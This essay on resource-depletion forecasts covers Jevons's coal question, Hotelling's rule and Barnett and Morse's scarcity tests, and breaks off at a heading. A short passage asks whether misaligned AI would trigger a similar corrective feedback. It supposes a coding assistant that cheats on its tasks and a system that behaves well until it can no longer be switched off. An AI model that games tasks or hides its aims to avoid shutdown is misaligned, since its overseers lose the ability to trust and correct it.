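# How prices, substitution and induced innovation answered resource scarcity, and whether misaligned AI would meet a similar correction

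## The depletion forecasts and the economists' answer

A depletion forecast is a prediction that an economy will exhaust, or nearly exhaust, a material it depends on, such as coal, timber, oil or copper. Writers have made such forecasts for about two centuries, and most of the shortages they described never arrived. Economists explain this mainly by a feedback through prices. When a resource becomes harder to get, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses less, switches to something else or invents a way to do without it. Governments need much less foresight when people can make money by removing a danger, so it matters which dangers are of this kind. It is far from obvious whether advanced AI is one of them.

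### The arithmetic of running out

The forecasts all use the same calculation. A mine that holds 100 tons of ore lasts a century if people dig one ton a year. If the amount dug grows by 3% a year, the mine lasts about 46 years. If it turns out to hold 500 tons, it lasts about 92 years at the same growth rate, which is only twice as long for five times the ore.

If a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, the stock lasts T = ln(1 + r × s) / r years. Because s is inside a logarithm, even a large error in the size of the stock changes T rather little. This is why the objection that much more of the resource remains underground has always been a weaker reply to the forecasters than it sounds. But the formula leaves out price. It assumes that use grows at the same rate until the stock runs out, with no rise in price to slow it.

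In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons calculated how long Britain's coal would last. He took the 83.6 million tons the country used in 1861, a growth rate of 3.5% a year, and the geologist Edward Hull's estimate that 83,000 million tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. That coal would have lasted nearly a thousand years at the 1861 rate of use, but little more than a hundred if use grew by 3.5% a year.

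Jevons worried that deeper mines would make coal expensive, perhaps within a lifetime, and that expensive fuel would end Britain's industrial lead. He did not think Britain would burn all its coal, and in his preface he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and made fun of readers who pictured the seams swept clean like a cellar. His concern with cost is closer to modern economics than his reputation suggests, but he went further by ruling out the ways Britain might escape the problem. He expected no substitute for coal, and he argued that burning it more efficiently would only increase the demand for it. He thought importing it was absurd because, by his reckoning, just matching Britain's supply at the time with American coal would take some 1,200 ships the size of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day.

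Bradley's *Resourceship* (2007) reports that growth in demand for coal slowed to 3% a year up to 1880, then to 2%, and to less than 1% after 1900, while inflation-adjusted prices stayed close to those of Jevons's time. British output did peak, in 1913 (Resilience, *Jevons' coal question*). Bradley blames the decline on labour rules, nationalisation and taxes, but he is arguing for the view of the Austrian school of economics, which emphasises the role of entrepreneurs and is sceptical of treating resources as fixed stocks. Whether or not his explanation is correct, Jevons was right that the growth rate could not last and wrong that ruinous prices would stop it.

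Forty-five years later the American forester Gifford Pinchot (1910), in *The Fight for Conservation*, estimated how long the country's timber would last. The highest official estimate put the standing stock at 2,500 billion board feet. Americans cut about 100 billion a year and the forests grew back at most 40 billion, which left a little over forty years. Elsewhere in the book he gave timber less than thirty years, anthracite coal fifty and bituminous coal less than two hundred. Pinchot admitted that estimates of this kind are "almost inevitably misleading", though he meant that consumption would rise and make matters worse. He then declared a timber famine certain, but it did not come. He also reported that the railways had found no satisfactory substitute for the wooden sleeper and that their best engineers believed they never would.

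After the Second World War, President Truman appointed a Materials Policy Commission, usually known as the Paley Commission after its chairman, William Paley. *Evolving Concerns*, a chapter of Tilton's *Depletion and the Long-run Availability of Mineral Commodities* (2001), quotes the commission's 1952 report, which described the problem as consumption growing at compound rates while resources did not. The commission thought this problem too large to be solved by the price changes that had cured earlier, local shortages. Yet it did not expect any material to run out. It said the country was running out of "the evident, the cheap, the accessible". Landsberg, in *Resources for Freedom in Retrospect*, regards this shift from quantities to costs as the commission's lasting contribution.

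Landsberg also checked the commission's projections for 1975. It expected American energy use to grow by 3% a year, and the actual rate was 3.1%. It expected demand for magnesium to grow about twentyfold, but demand rose by 425%. Landsberg was a friendly judge, since he worked at Resources for the Future, a research institute that grew out of the commission, but he still listed clear misses. The institute's own large survey, *Resources in America's Future*, kept the emphasis on cost and said the good outlook depended on technology continuing to improve, a condition that later optimists sometimes dropped.

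The best-known forecast of all appeared in 1972. For the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, Donella Meadows and her co-authors built a computer model of the world economy, and they also printed lifetimes for the known reserves of 19 minerals and fuels, using the formula above. Some of their figures, in years from about 1970:

| Resource | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
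|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |

Taken literally, the third column implies that the world would run out of gold by about 1979 and oil by about 1990. Critics have often read it that way, which is a little unfair to the book. For chromium, the authors ran a separate model in which the price rises, users economise and other metals replace it in some uses. This gave a lifetime of 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20 more. They also wrote that their world model offered "prediction" only "in the most limited sense of the word". They did commit themselves to the claim that, if demand kept growing exponentially, most of the important minerals and fuels would be extremely costly in a hundred years, a date that is still decades away.

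At first, events seemed to support the forecasts. Arab producers cut off oil to the United States and the Netherlands in 1973, OPEC tripled the world price, and the prices of many other minerals rose at the same time. Then, as *Evolving Concerns* recounts, the real prices of oil and many other minerals fell through the 1980s and 1990s, when the economist Julian Simon won a bet on metal prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich.

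### Two kinds of scarcity

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "scarcity." Physical scarcity means that less of a resource remains in nature, while economic scarcity means that society must give up more to obtain another unit of it. Economists usually measure economic scarcity by the real price, which is adjusted for general inflation, so copper counts as more expensive only if its price has risen relative to the prices of other goods.

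A mineral becomes physically scarcer with every ton mined. Its economic scarcity depends on how much is left, but also on the tools, the miners' skill and the available substitutes. If the ore in a mine becomes a tenth poorer while a new drill halves the labour needed to extract it, the mineral is physically scarcer but economically more plentiful. Whale oil is the stock example, since petroleum and electricity made it dispensable while the whales were disappearing. The economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse built their 1963 test of American resource costs on this distinction between physical and economic scarcity. Economic scarcity can also rise while physical scarcity barely changes. In 1973 the price of oil rose sharply after the embargo, although the amount in the ground was practically the same as before.

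Some economists think the profession leaned too far towards the second meaning. Daly (1974), in *Steady-State Economics versus Growthmania*, attacked the orthodox habit of treating all scarcity as relative, one good against another, and wanted absolute scarcity taken seriously. Defenders of the price system have granted that he has a point. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, was scathing about *The Limits to Growth* and its sequel, but wrote, "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it."

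### The feedback, link by link

In a corrective feedback, a growing problem creates the incentive and the means to reduce it. As a resource is depleted, extraction costs rise and push up its price. The higher price encourages exploration, thrift, substitution and invention, which bring the price down again. Jevons saw no such escape from expensive coal, but he recorded a good example of one in his history of the English iron trade, which had once used wood as its fuel.

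Producers usually work the best deposits first, shallow seams before deep ones, so extraction costs gradually rise long before depletion is near. Jevons expected the price of fuel to double once British pits averaged 2,000 feet deep. If a resource stayed cheap to extract until the last unit, its extraction costs would give no warning of depletion.

The price then has to reflect the cost, which requires an owner who can charge for the resource and a government that lets the price move. Price controls in some consuming countries prevented this in the 1970s, and *Evolving Concerns* holds them partly responsible for the pain of those years. In early modern England, the price of wood did reflect its scarcity. By 1747, according to figures Jevons cites, the wood that ironmasters burned as charcoal had doubled or trebled in price and cost six or eight times as much as coal. He adds that woodland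 was shrinking largely because landowners earned more from pasture. This is economic scarcity in the strict sense, because the country had to give up cattle to get more wood.

A high price relieves scarcity only if there are deposits still to find, users who are able to switch, and inventors who expect to profit. The ironmasters first tried to find new supplies of wood. Towards the end of the seventeenth century, part of the trade moved to Ireland, shipping English ore to Irish forests, and within a few years it had stripped those too. Householders switched to coal more easily. According to a chronicle of the period, London ladies who had lately refused to enter a room with a coal fire now saw coal burning in the best chambers. Smelting iron with coal was much harder. An inventor took out the first patent for it in about 1612. Dud Dudley managed it in 1621 and sold his pig iron at £4 a ton,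 against £6 or £7 for iron made with charcoal, until rival ironmasters and the Civil War ruined him. Abraham Darby opened his works at Coalbrookdale in 1709, but the business was not thriving on coke until the 1750s.

The correction came about 140 years after the first patent. In the meantime, Jevons reports, contemporaries believed that English iron output had fallen to a tenth of its former level. The theory doesn't specify how quickly the response will come, and a country can suffer a century of scarcity before it does.

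The last step is the return to a lower price, which requires the responses to outpace the growth of demand. Thrift may not help, because using less of a resource for each unit of output can raise total use and deplete the resource sooner. When Scottish ironmasters began to blow hot air into their furnaces, the coal needed for a ton of iron dropped from seven tons to about two. Iron became cheaper, people bought far more of it, and by Jevons's figures the furnaces' total coal use rose almost ninefold between 1830 and 1863.

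How much do the responses have to deliver? Nordhaus worked it out for a simple model economy with fixed land and a shrinking stock of resources. Income per head keeps growing as long as

h > (1 − ω − δ) × n + λ × μ

where h is the yearly rate of technical progress, n is population growth, μ is the share of the remaining resources that people use up each year, and ω, δ and λ are the weights of labour, capital and natural resources in production. Nordhaus set the weights at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, population growth at 1% and resource use at 0.5%. Technical progress then has to exceed 0.25% a year. In the developed countries it had historically run at 1 to 2%.

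That comfortable margin rests on an assumption about substitution. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another when their relative price changes. Nordhaus's formula sets it at one, so the economy can get by on ever smaller amounts of any resource provided it has enough of everything else. If the elasticity is below one, the resource becomes essential, and without technical progress output must eventually shrink as fast as the resource does, however prices adjust. Nordhaus concluded that the dispute was empirical and that economists would have gone too far if they had called the pessimists' scenario impossible. His model also takes the rate of technical progress as given, so it shows that progress could have outpaced depletion but not that high prices caused the progress.

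All of this concerns resources that somebody owns and sells, which Nordhaus calls "appropriable". The owner of a coal seam gains by charging more as it thins out, but nobody owns the air that takes up the smoke. Smoke is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it and is missing from the price. The air can therefore get steadily worse while coal stays cheap, and no one earns anything by cleaning it. Nordhaus wrote that by the early 1990s economists had come to expect the real limits to growth to come from wastes too great for the planet to absorb, or from governments too weak or unskilled to make polluters pay.

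### Two questions

The first, historical question is how well the evidence on costs, prices, reserves and patents supports each link in the loop, and how much of the outcome would have happened anyway through technical progress that scarcity did not cause.

The second question is whether the risks from misaligned AI would set off a similar correction. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It can be highly competent, because the fault is in its aims. Misalignment does not deplete a stock of anything, but the conditions for correction carry over fairly directly. The trouble would have to appear early, hurt the people able to fix it, and leave them time to act. A coding assistant that cheats on its tasks may well lose its maker customers, and the maker will then want to fix it. A system that behaved well until nobody could switch it off would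 not hurt its maker before then.

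## How future scarcity is supposed to enter today's price

A price that follows present extraction costs, as Jevons expected the price of coal to do, rises only after extraction has become harder. Economists also describe a mechanism that would raise the price much earlier. A mine owner who expects ore to be valuable in thirty years will leave some in the ground to sell later, and today's buyers will have to pay more for the rest.

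The American economist Harold Hotelling set out the theory in "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources" (1931). According to *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois 2009), he was responding to the conservation movement, to which Pinchot had belonged. The movement argued that private owners would use up minerals too fast. Hotelling reasoned that competing owners would deplete a resource at the rate best for society if several demanding conditions were met.

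### Why the rent grows at the interest rate

Suppose a ton of ore sells for 50 and costs 30 to extract, so the owner clears 20. At 5% interest, that 20 will be worth 21 in a year. If owners expect to clear more than 21 by waiting, they will wait. That shifts supply from this year to next, which raises this year's price and lowers next year's until waiting no longer pays. If they expect to clear less than 21, they will sell now, which lowers this year's price and raises next year's. When owners can clear 20 this year, they will sell some ore in both years only if they expect to clear exactly 21 next year.

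Economists call this margin the scarcity rent. It is the part of a resource's price above its marginal extraction cost that reflects the value of keeping the resource for later. Marginal extraction cost means the cost of the most expensive unit the market still takes. With p for the price, c for the marginal extraction cost, v for the scarcity rent, r for the interest rate and t for the number of years from now:

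p(t) = c + v(t), where v(t) = v(0) × (1 + r)^t

Hotelling's rule is that the rent grows at the rate of interest. The price grows more slowly because only part of it is rent. Schmidt (1988), in *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?*, gives the growth rate of the price as r × (1 − c/p), where r is the interest rate, c is the extraction cost and p is the price. In the example, that is 5% × 20/50, or 2% in the first year.

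The rule fixes how fast the rent grows but not its starting level, since a rent of 5 or 40 could grow at 5%. The starting level depends on what happens when the resource runs out. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, assumed that a backstop technology would take over, meaning a costlier but practically unlimited substitute that caps the resource's price. He was thinking of electricity from breeder or fusion reactors. If the backstop costs 100, nobody will pay more than 100 for ore, so with an extraction cost of 30 the rent can never exceed 70. Starting from 20 and growing at 5% a year, the rent reaches 70 in about 26 years.

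| Years from now | Extraction cost | Scarcity rent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 33 | 63 |
| 20 | 30 | 53 | 83 |
| 26 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The ore has to run out just as the price reaches 100. If some were left over, its owners would hold an asset that no longer gained value, and they would have done better to sell it earlier at a lower price. If the ore ran out sooner, anyone who had kept a ton back could have sold it for 100, so owners would hold back more and the starting price would be higher. An economist can find the right starting price by trial and error, adding up what people would buy along the price path that follows from each guess and comparing the total with the stock.

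It is easier to see what the rent means by working backwards from the switch to the backstop, T years from now:

v(0) = (backstop cost − c) / (1 + r)^T

If society uses a ton of ore today, it will have one ton less in 26 years and will have to pay 100 for the substitute instead of 30 to dig the ore. That extra 70, discounted at 5% a year for 26 years, is worth about 20 now. A buyer who pays 50 today therefore pays 30 for the digging and 20 for the future cost of doing without that ton.

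News about the future changes the price immediately. Suppose, as Nordhaus did in his example, that people use the same amount each year whatever the price. If prospectors double the known stock, the switch to the backstop moves from 26 years away to 51, today's rent drops from 20 to about 6, and the price falls from 50 to about 36 before anyone has mined the new ore. (With a realistic demand curve, people would use the cheaper ore faster, so the price would fall less.) If engineers instead find a way to build the backstop for 80 rather than 100, the final rent falls to 50, today's rent to about 14 and today's price to about 44, 26 years before anyone uses the invention.

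Discounting also limits how far ahead the price can signal scarcity. If the ore will last a hundred years, rent makes up only about 0.5 of today's price of 30.5, even when every owner knows exactly when the ore will run out. Nordhaus warned that the later rise could come as "a big surprise". If rent starts at one-twentieth of the price and interest is 10%, the price rises by 8% in the first decade, 19% in the second, 41% in the third and 76% in the fourth. A manufacturer who extrapolated from the first decade would build a factory unsuited to the later prices.

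### What owners would have to know

The basic model assumes that owners know the size of the stock, the cost of extracting it, all future demand, and the cost and date of the backstop. Extraction costs do not change, and owners can extract at any rate. They compete with one another, and their property is secure enough to make waiting to extract worthwhile. Hotelling's further claim that the result is best for society also requires that the interest rate match the rate at which society discounts the future, and that extraction harm nobody outside the market.

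Nobody has all of this knowledge, but in principle markets could substitute for some of it. Nordhaus pointed out that the theory requires futures markets where people in 1973 could trade petroleum for delivery in 2000. It also requires insurance against events such as the failure of breeder reactors. These markets did not exist. Investors could still buy a deposit, hold it for a year and sell it, but they only had to guess next year's price to do so.

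Suppose the rent in the example starts at 10 instead of 20. It still grows at 5% a year, so a trader who looks one year ahead finds nothing wrong. If people use the same amount each year, the ore runs out after 26 years as before, but by then the price has climbed only from 40 to 65, and it must jump to 100 almost overnight. Even a rent of zero passes this one-year test "for a while", as Nordhaus put it. To detect the error, someone has to add up demand over several decades and compare it with the stock, and Nordhaus doubted that many planners could do this or even wanted to. He also thought that risk and taxes pushed owners' discount rates above society's, which would lead owners to sell too early. He concluded that the existing American market was "an unreliable means of pricing and allocating exhaustible appropriable natural resources".

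Even a market that met every condition could treat later generations badly. In *The Scarcity of Resource Economics* (1986), a paper mainly about how scarcity is measured, the economist Richard Norgaard argued that if only the present generation has rights to resources, using them all up can count as efficient. Rents and the interest rate both depend on who holds the rights, and people born a century from now cannot bid in today's market.

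### Versions in which the price can fall

The basic rule implies that if extraction costs stay the same, the price must rise every year. Since real mineral prices have often fallen for decades, economists have looked for realistic changes to the model that would allow prices to fall.

Hotelling knew that extraction costs tend to rise as a deposit is worked. When they do, the rent grows more slowly than the interest rate and may eventually shrink to zero. Mining then stops with ore still in the ground, because extracting it would cost more than anyone will pay. This is a better description of how mines actually close, but it does not explain falling prices, because costs rise by more than the rent shrinks.

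Technical progress, which Margaret Slade added to the model in 1982, does explain them. Suppose a ton of ore again sells for 50, but now costs 45 to extract and earns a rent of only 5. Better machinery lowers the extraction cost by 2% a year, while the rent grows at 5%. At first the cost falls by more than the rent rises, and after 20 years the price is down to about 43. It is back up to 46 after 30 years and reaches 74 after 50. Slade's price path is therefore U-shaped, and an observer during the first two decades would see the resource get steadily cheaper even as its rent more than doubled.

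In 1978, Robert Pindyck derived a U-shaped price path by letting producers explore. In his model, the stock isn't fixed, but a given exploration effort finds less over time. An industry that starts with small reserves builds them up, which makes production cheaper and lowers the price. Later, discoveries dwindle, producers run their reserves down, and the price climbs. An unexpected discovery lowers the price at once, as doubling the stock did in the example above.

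Market power also changes the price path. A monopolist generally starts with a higher price and raises it more slowly than competing owners would. If a backstop is available at a price of 100, the monopolist may hold its price just below 100 for a long time to keep the backstop out of the market. The scarcity rent keeps rising during that time, but the rise isn't visible in the flat price.

These additions make the theory more believable and much harder to test. Livernois simulated a hundred periods of a price that obeyed Hotelling's rule, adding technical progress, four unexpected discoveries and some random noise. He reports that an econometrician who saw only the first fifty or sixty periods would find hardly any sign of the rule. Most real price series go back little more than a century.

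### What the tests found

Schmidt ran the simplest test, using data on copper, iron, lead, zinc and petroleum from 1870 to 1986. If the basic rule holds and extraction costs are negligible, a mineral's price should rise one percentage point faster for each percentage point added to the interest rate. The estimated effects were negative, but the data were so noisy that Schmidt could not formally reject either the rule or the hypothesis that interest rates had no effect. He thought the theory's users had repeatedly underestimated how much supply and demand respond to price.

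A better test would track the rent itself, but mining companies do not publish it. Researchers have to estimate marginal cost and subtract it from the price, and the remainder may include monopoly profit as well as scarcity rent. Livernois reviews studies of Canadian nickel that faced this problem. Kenneth Stollery found a margin that grew fairly steadily from 1947 to 1974, as Hotelling would have expected. Robert Cairns then noticed that the margin was a nearly constant share of the price, which would also happen if the dominant producer, INCO, added a fixed percentage markup. Gregory Ellis and Robert Halvorsen later separated monopoly profit from scarcity rent and attributed most of the margin to INCO's market power. Cairns estimated that scarcity rent was at most 5% of the metal's value, at a time when Canada's known nickel reserves were about seventy times its yearly output.

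Studies of individual mines gave the rule less support. Scott Farrow used monthly figures from an underground mine for 1975 to 1981 to calculate the interest rate at which its rent appeared to be growing, and got a negative rate in every version he tried. Denise Young rejected the rule for fourteen Canadian copper mines. Slade and Henry Thille reanalyzed Young's mines in 1997, allowing for risk. Future prices are uncertain, so owners of ore in the ground may want a return above or below the ordinary interest rate, depending on whether the ore tends to gain value when their other assets do. With this adjustment, Slade and Thille could no longer reject the rule. They warned against treating that as confirmation, because their test had little statistical power and their estimates implied that owners spread their risks more widely than was plausible.

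The most favourable result comes from timber. Logging firms in the Pacific Northwest bid at public auctions for the right to cut old-growth forest, which takes centuries to replace and is in effect non-renewable. The winning bid is a fairly direct measure of scarcity rent, so researchers don't have to estimate the rent from costs. Livernois, Thille and Xianqiang Zhang found that the bids behaved as though owners required a return of 8.6% a year, a believable rate, although this test was weak too. Loggers can see how much old forest is left, whereas mining companies keep revising their estimates of what is underground, and each revision moves the rent off its earlier path.

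Other researchers have looked at what buyers pay for reserves. If the rent grows at the interest rate, a ton that will be mined in twenty years has the same present value as one mined today, so a ton in the ground should sell for today's price minus today's extraction cost, which is 20 in the example. Merton Miller and Charles Upton found that the value of American oil and gas companies was about 0.9 of the predicted figure. With newer data they got 0.5, and the oil economist Morris Adelman found roughly the same in actual sales. Part of the shortfall arises because the pressure in an oil reservoir limits how fast its owner can pump. But this limit also means that owners lack the freedom over timing that the rule assumes.

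Hart and Spiro (2011), in *The elephant in Hotelling's room*, reviewed earlier estimates of scarcity rents for oil and coal, made their own calculations, and concluded that the rents had been marginal or non-existent in the past and almost certainly did not dominate prices when they wrote. Hamilton (2008), in *Understanding Crude Oil Prices*, judged that the rent had been negligible in the 1997 oil price but could be starting to matter. The rent is measured against the cost of the most expensive barrel in use, so it can be small even though a Saudi well produces oil for a fraction of the world price. The Saudi margin comes largely from having cheaper oil than other producers and from OPEC's limits on output.

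Livernois concluded that scarcity rent "may actually have been the least important determinant of price so far". He still defends the rule because it follows if owners think about the future and want to make the most of their property, and he notes that no observed price path contradicts it. The lack of a contradiction is weak support, because he also grants that almost any path is possible under the rule once costs, discoveries and market structure can change.

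Rents may be small because owners looked ahead and correctly saw that depletion was distant or that the backstop would be cheap, in which case the rent should be close to zero under the theory itself. They may also be small because owners never considered future scarcity. Livernois quotes Cairns's view that mining firms make no effort to take scarcity rent into account when they decide how much to produce, and worry instead about volatile markets, technology and costs.

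### Norgaard's objection

Economists who treat prices as evidence about scarcity need the first explanation to be right. Norgaard's objection, published in this form in *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity* (1990), is that they cannot show it is. If owners know how scarce a resource is and act on that knowledge, the price will reflect the scarcity, but then economists could ask the owners instead of studying prices. "Indeed, we would only have to ask one of them!" he wrote. If the owners do not know, the price is as likely to reflect their ignorance as the actual scarcity. An outsider cannot tell whether they know without finding out independently how scarce the resource is, which is what the price was meant to reveal.

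Norgaard applied the same argument to extraction costs. Rising costs indicate depletion only if producers know which deposits are cheapest and work those first. In the American oil and gas industry they often did not. Norgaard cites a 1944 study by Harold Barger and Sam Schurr, who found that producers kept moving to new fields with more productive wells than the old ones. Costs in such an industry can fall because someone happened to find a better field, and an economist who attributes the fall to better technology will be mistaken. Norgaard wanted economists to keep measuring costs but to combine them with direct evidence on the quality of deposits and on changes in technique.

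The objection is strongest against the claim that a low price proves the distant future is safe, but it goes too far in treating knowledge as all or nothing. Each of a thousand owners may know something about a few deposits, and trading can combine what they know into a price that none of them could have worked out alone. Still, a price can only reflect what somebody knows. If no one has surveyed the deep deposits or can foresee the next technology, the price may be far too high or far too low.

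Another reply concedes most of this but holds that prices can respond to present costs without foresight. Suppose every owner in the example ignores the future and the rent is zero. As miners finish the easy ore, the cost of a ton climbs from 30 to 40 and then to 60, and the price climbs with it. Users economise and inventors start work on substitutes, though none of them has a forecast. The English ironmasters did not need to predict the supply of wood to see that coal was worth trying. This reply also fits the evidence better than Hotelling's mechanism. If scarcity rents were as small as the studies suggest, most of the pressure on users must have come from extraction costs and whatever cartels and monopolies added.

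This reply requires giving up Hotelling's claim that the market saves the right amount for later. With no rent, ore sells for 30 when its full cost to society is 50, and people use too much of it. A low price also stops being evidence about the future, because it shows only that the ore now being mined is cheap to extract.

The most serious loss is time to prepare, because without a rent, the price before the ore runs out rises only as fast as extraction gets harder. If the ore in the example cost 30 to extract right up to the last ton, buyers would pay 30 one year and 100 the next. An engineer who wanted the backstop ready in time would have to start while ore was still cheap and few people saw any reason to pay for the work.

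## Barnett and Morse's test of rising scarcity

Some economists have preferred to study costs that producers have already paid, because an outsider cannot tell how much foresight a price reflects. In *Scarcity and Growth*, Barnett and Morse (1963) asked whether the United States had needed more and more labour and capital to produce farm goods, minerals, timber and fish between 1870 and 1957. They concluded that resources had not become scarcer, except for timber. More than twenty years later, Norgaard still called theirs the only major economic inquiry into the question.

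Barnett had published a trial run of the test two years earlier, in *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity* (1961). He complained that economists and the public treated growing scarcity as self-evident. Admiral Rickover, for example, had told television viewers in 1956 that minerals and fuels would run short within a generation or two. Barnett pointed out that resources can be limited without being scarce, as they were for Adam and Eve.

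According to Krautkraemer (2005), in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, the American population grew fourfold over the period, total output twentyfold and the use of minerals fortyfold. This growth made the test demanding, because if depletion was going to make extraction harder anywhere, it should have done so in the United States during those years.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

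The idea that Barnett and Morse tested goes back to Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, English economists of the early nineteenth century. Ricardo supposed that people farm the best land first, so each further bushel takes more work. Barnett and van Muiswinkel (1980), in *Minerals Scarcity and Economic Change*, applied this to minerals in a parable about two countries that differ only in how much high-grade ore they have. The countries grow identically for a thousand years, until one has to start mining poorer ore. Its minerals then become more expensive, its wages fall behind and its growth slows. The parable leaves out exploration, trade and invention.

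The strong hypothesis is that the same thing happens in a real economy in spite of all its inventions, so that unit extraction cost rises over time:

unit cost = (L + C) / O

Here L is labour, C is capital and O is the output of the resource industry. Barnett and Morse combined labour and capital by turning each into an index and weighting the two by their importance in production. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.75 and capital 0.25, and a steam shovel cuts the labour needed for a ton of ore by 60% while raising the capital needed by 20%. The combined index falls from 100 to 60. An index of labour alone would fall to 40 and overstate the saving.

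A resource can become more expensive relative to other goods even as its unit cost falls. Suppose a day's work digs twice as much ore as it used to, but could now make four times as much cloth. A ton of ore then takes half as much labour as before, but that labour could make twice as much cloth. The weak hypothesis allows for this by holding that extractive products become more expensive relative to everything else. Economists can test it by dividing unit cost in the resource industries by unit cost in the rest of the economy, or by comparing prices. These relative measures are closer to what economists usually mean by scarcity.

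Barnett and van Muiswinkel wrote that if the strong hypothesis were true, growth would eventually stop and reverse, and drastic controls on population and consumption might be justified. If only the weak hypothesis were true, growth would be somewhat slower, and the right policy might be more mining research or nothing at all. They thought the weak hypothesis was more likely to be correct and that the public mostly believed the strong one.

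### What the American figures showed

Krautkraemer reprints the main results, as index numbers with 1929 set at 100:

| Cost per unit of output | 1870–1900 | 1910 | 1919 | 1929 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, labour and capital | 132 | 121 | 114 | 100 | 66 |
| Minerals, labour and capital | 211 | 185 | 164 | 100 | 47 |
| Rest of the economy, labour and capital | 136 | 115 | 118 | 100 | 68 |
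| Saw logs, labour only | 59 | 67 | 108 | 100 | 90 |
| Rest of the economy, labour only | 162 | 121 | 126 | 100 | 69 |

By 1957 a unit of farm output took half as much labour and capital as in the late nineteenth century, and a unit of minerals less than a quarter as much. Costs in both industries fell faster after about 1920, although the strong hypothesis predicted that they would rise. Commercial fishing also became cheaper. In a trial run, Barnett found that output per unit of labour in extraction as a whole had grown by between 1% and 2% a year. Farming, mining, logging and fishing employed about 56% of American workers in 1880 and about 14% in 1955.

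The table also has the figures for the cost version of the weak test. Farm costs fell at almost exactly the same pace as costs in the rest of the economy, so the ratio between them was about the same in 1957 as at the start. Mineral costs fell much faster, and their ratio to costs in the rest of the economy dropped by more than half.

The price version of the weak test came out less favourably. Barnett's 1961 figures compare the prices of extractive goods with wholesale prices in general, with the average for 1947–49 set at 100:

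| Relative price | 1870 | 1900 | 1929 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All extractive goods | 78 | 68 | 89 | 87 |
| Agriculture | 69 | 68 | 89 | 77 |
| Minerals | 119 | 73 | 96 | 110 |
| Timber | 27 | 40 | 53 | 109 |

The relative price of extractive goods as a group rose by a little more than 10% over 86 years. Barnett thought this too small to mean much, because relative prices had moved by at least that much almost twenty times during that period, with wars, slumps and the weather.

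Minerals are a harder case, because between 1900 and the mid-1950s their relative price rose by half while their relative unit cost fell by more than half. Barnett noticed that nearly all of the price rise came in one step around the First World War, and that the price was level before and after. Depletion should act gradually, so he suspected a change in the structure of the industry. He also pointed out that a price covers everything a mine pays for, whereas his productivity figures covered only labour. If mines had come to buy more machinery, materials and fuel for each worker, labour productivity could have risen sharply without any fall in the full cost of minerals. The 1963 index added capital but still left out fuel and materials.

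Both versions assume that everything apart from resources affected the two parts of the economy equally. Barnett called this assumption "strenuous" and listed ways it could fail, from farm price supports to cheaper transport. Imports are an important one, because if foreign ore drives the worst domestic mines out of business, the average cost of those that remain will fall. The United States went from net exporter to net importer of minerals in the 1920s and 1930s. Barnett denied that imports proved domestic scarcity, and compared the idea to concluding that teenagers mow lawns because adults can't. But he agreed that testing whether the country could have supplied itself would require a different design.

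The economist William Vickrey, commenting on the 1961 paper, pointed out another bias, one that favours mining. A ton of copper is the same product in 1870 and 1957, but cars and refrigerators keep improving, and statisticians miss much of the improvement. They therefore understate progress in manufacturing, which makes mining look better by comparison than it should.

### Why timber was the exception

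The labour needed for a unit of saw logs rose by about half between the late nineteenth century and 1957, and relative to the rest of the economy it rose more than threefold. Most of the absolute increase came between 1910 and 1919, and the labour needed fell slightly afterwards. Barnett's price series also shows an increase, with timber roughly four times as expensive relative to other goods in the 1950s as in 1870. The increase was in lumber, while pulpwood, which mills can make from smaller trees, showed no upward trend before the Second World War.

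The most likely explanation, and the one Ricardo would have given, is that American loggers were using up old-growth forests and started with the trees that were easiest to reach. Miners also used up their best deposits, but they found new ones and learned to work poorer rock. Loggers made no comparable discoveries or savings in labour before the stock of easily reached timber shrank.

Barnett thought Pinchot was right that timber prices would rise but wrong to predict a timber famine. Timber output peaked in 1907, and in the 1950s it was no higher than at the turn of the century, although the economy had grown enormously. Builders, railways and householders had switched to other materials and fuels or used wood more sparingly. Timber is treated as the exception because it became scarcer by both measures, but it fits the theory of corrective feedback better than that suggests, because the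 economy came to depend on it less.

### Self-generating technological change

Barnett and Morse devoted a chapter to what they called self-generating technological change. They meant that each technical advance opens the way to others, so a modern economy produces advances continually. Ricardo and Malthus had treated inventions as lucky interruptions in a losing struggle with nature. Barnett and van Muiswinkel later described technical progress as a built-in feature of modern economies.

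Progress of this kind undermines the assumption that people move steadily from better resources to worse ones, because which resources are better depends on technology. People used copper and tin early, iron later and the light metals last, although aluminium is far more abundant than tin. The quality of deposits also declines in steps, and some of the steps are very wide. Once engineers can extract magnesium from sea water, each further ton is no harder to get than the last for as long as matters in practice. Moving from the rich ores of Minnesota's Mesabi range to taconite, a low-grade iron ore, should have made iron more expensive. But Barnett and van Muiswinkel cite a study which found that iron from taconite was cheaper, since the processed ore saved fuel, labour and capital in the blast furnace.

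Johnson and Bennett's *Increasing Resource Scarcity* (1980) summarises Barnett and Morse's explanation as two causes: better technology for extracting and processing resources, and a shift from scarcer resources to more plentiful ones under the pressure of demand. Only the shift clearly depends on scarcity. Technical progress that generates itself would reduce mining costs, as it reduced factory costs, even if no mineral ever became harder to find. Barnett was impressed by inventions that economic pressure prompted, but his cost figures do not distinguish them from inventions that would have come anyway. Farm costs fell only as fast as costs elsewhere, which suggests that much of the progress was general.

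The classical economists had placed the limits to growth in nature, but Barnett and Morse wrote in *Man is the measure*, an extract from their book, that "we see them as residing more in man". They doubted whether society's ways of making choices would keep up with the growing range of choices open to it.

### The retests

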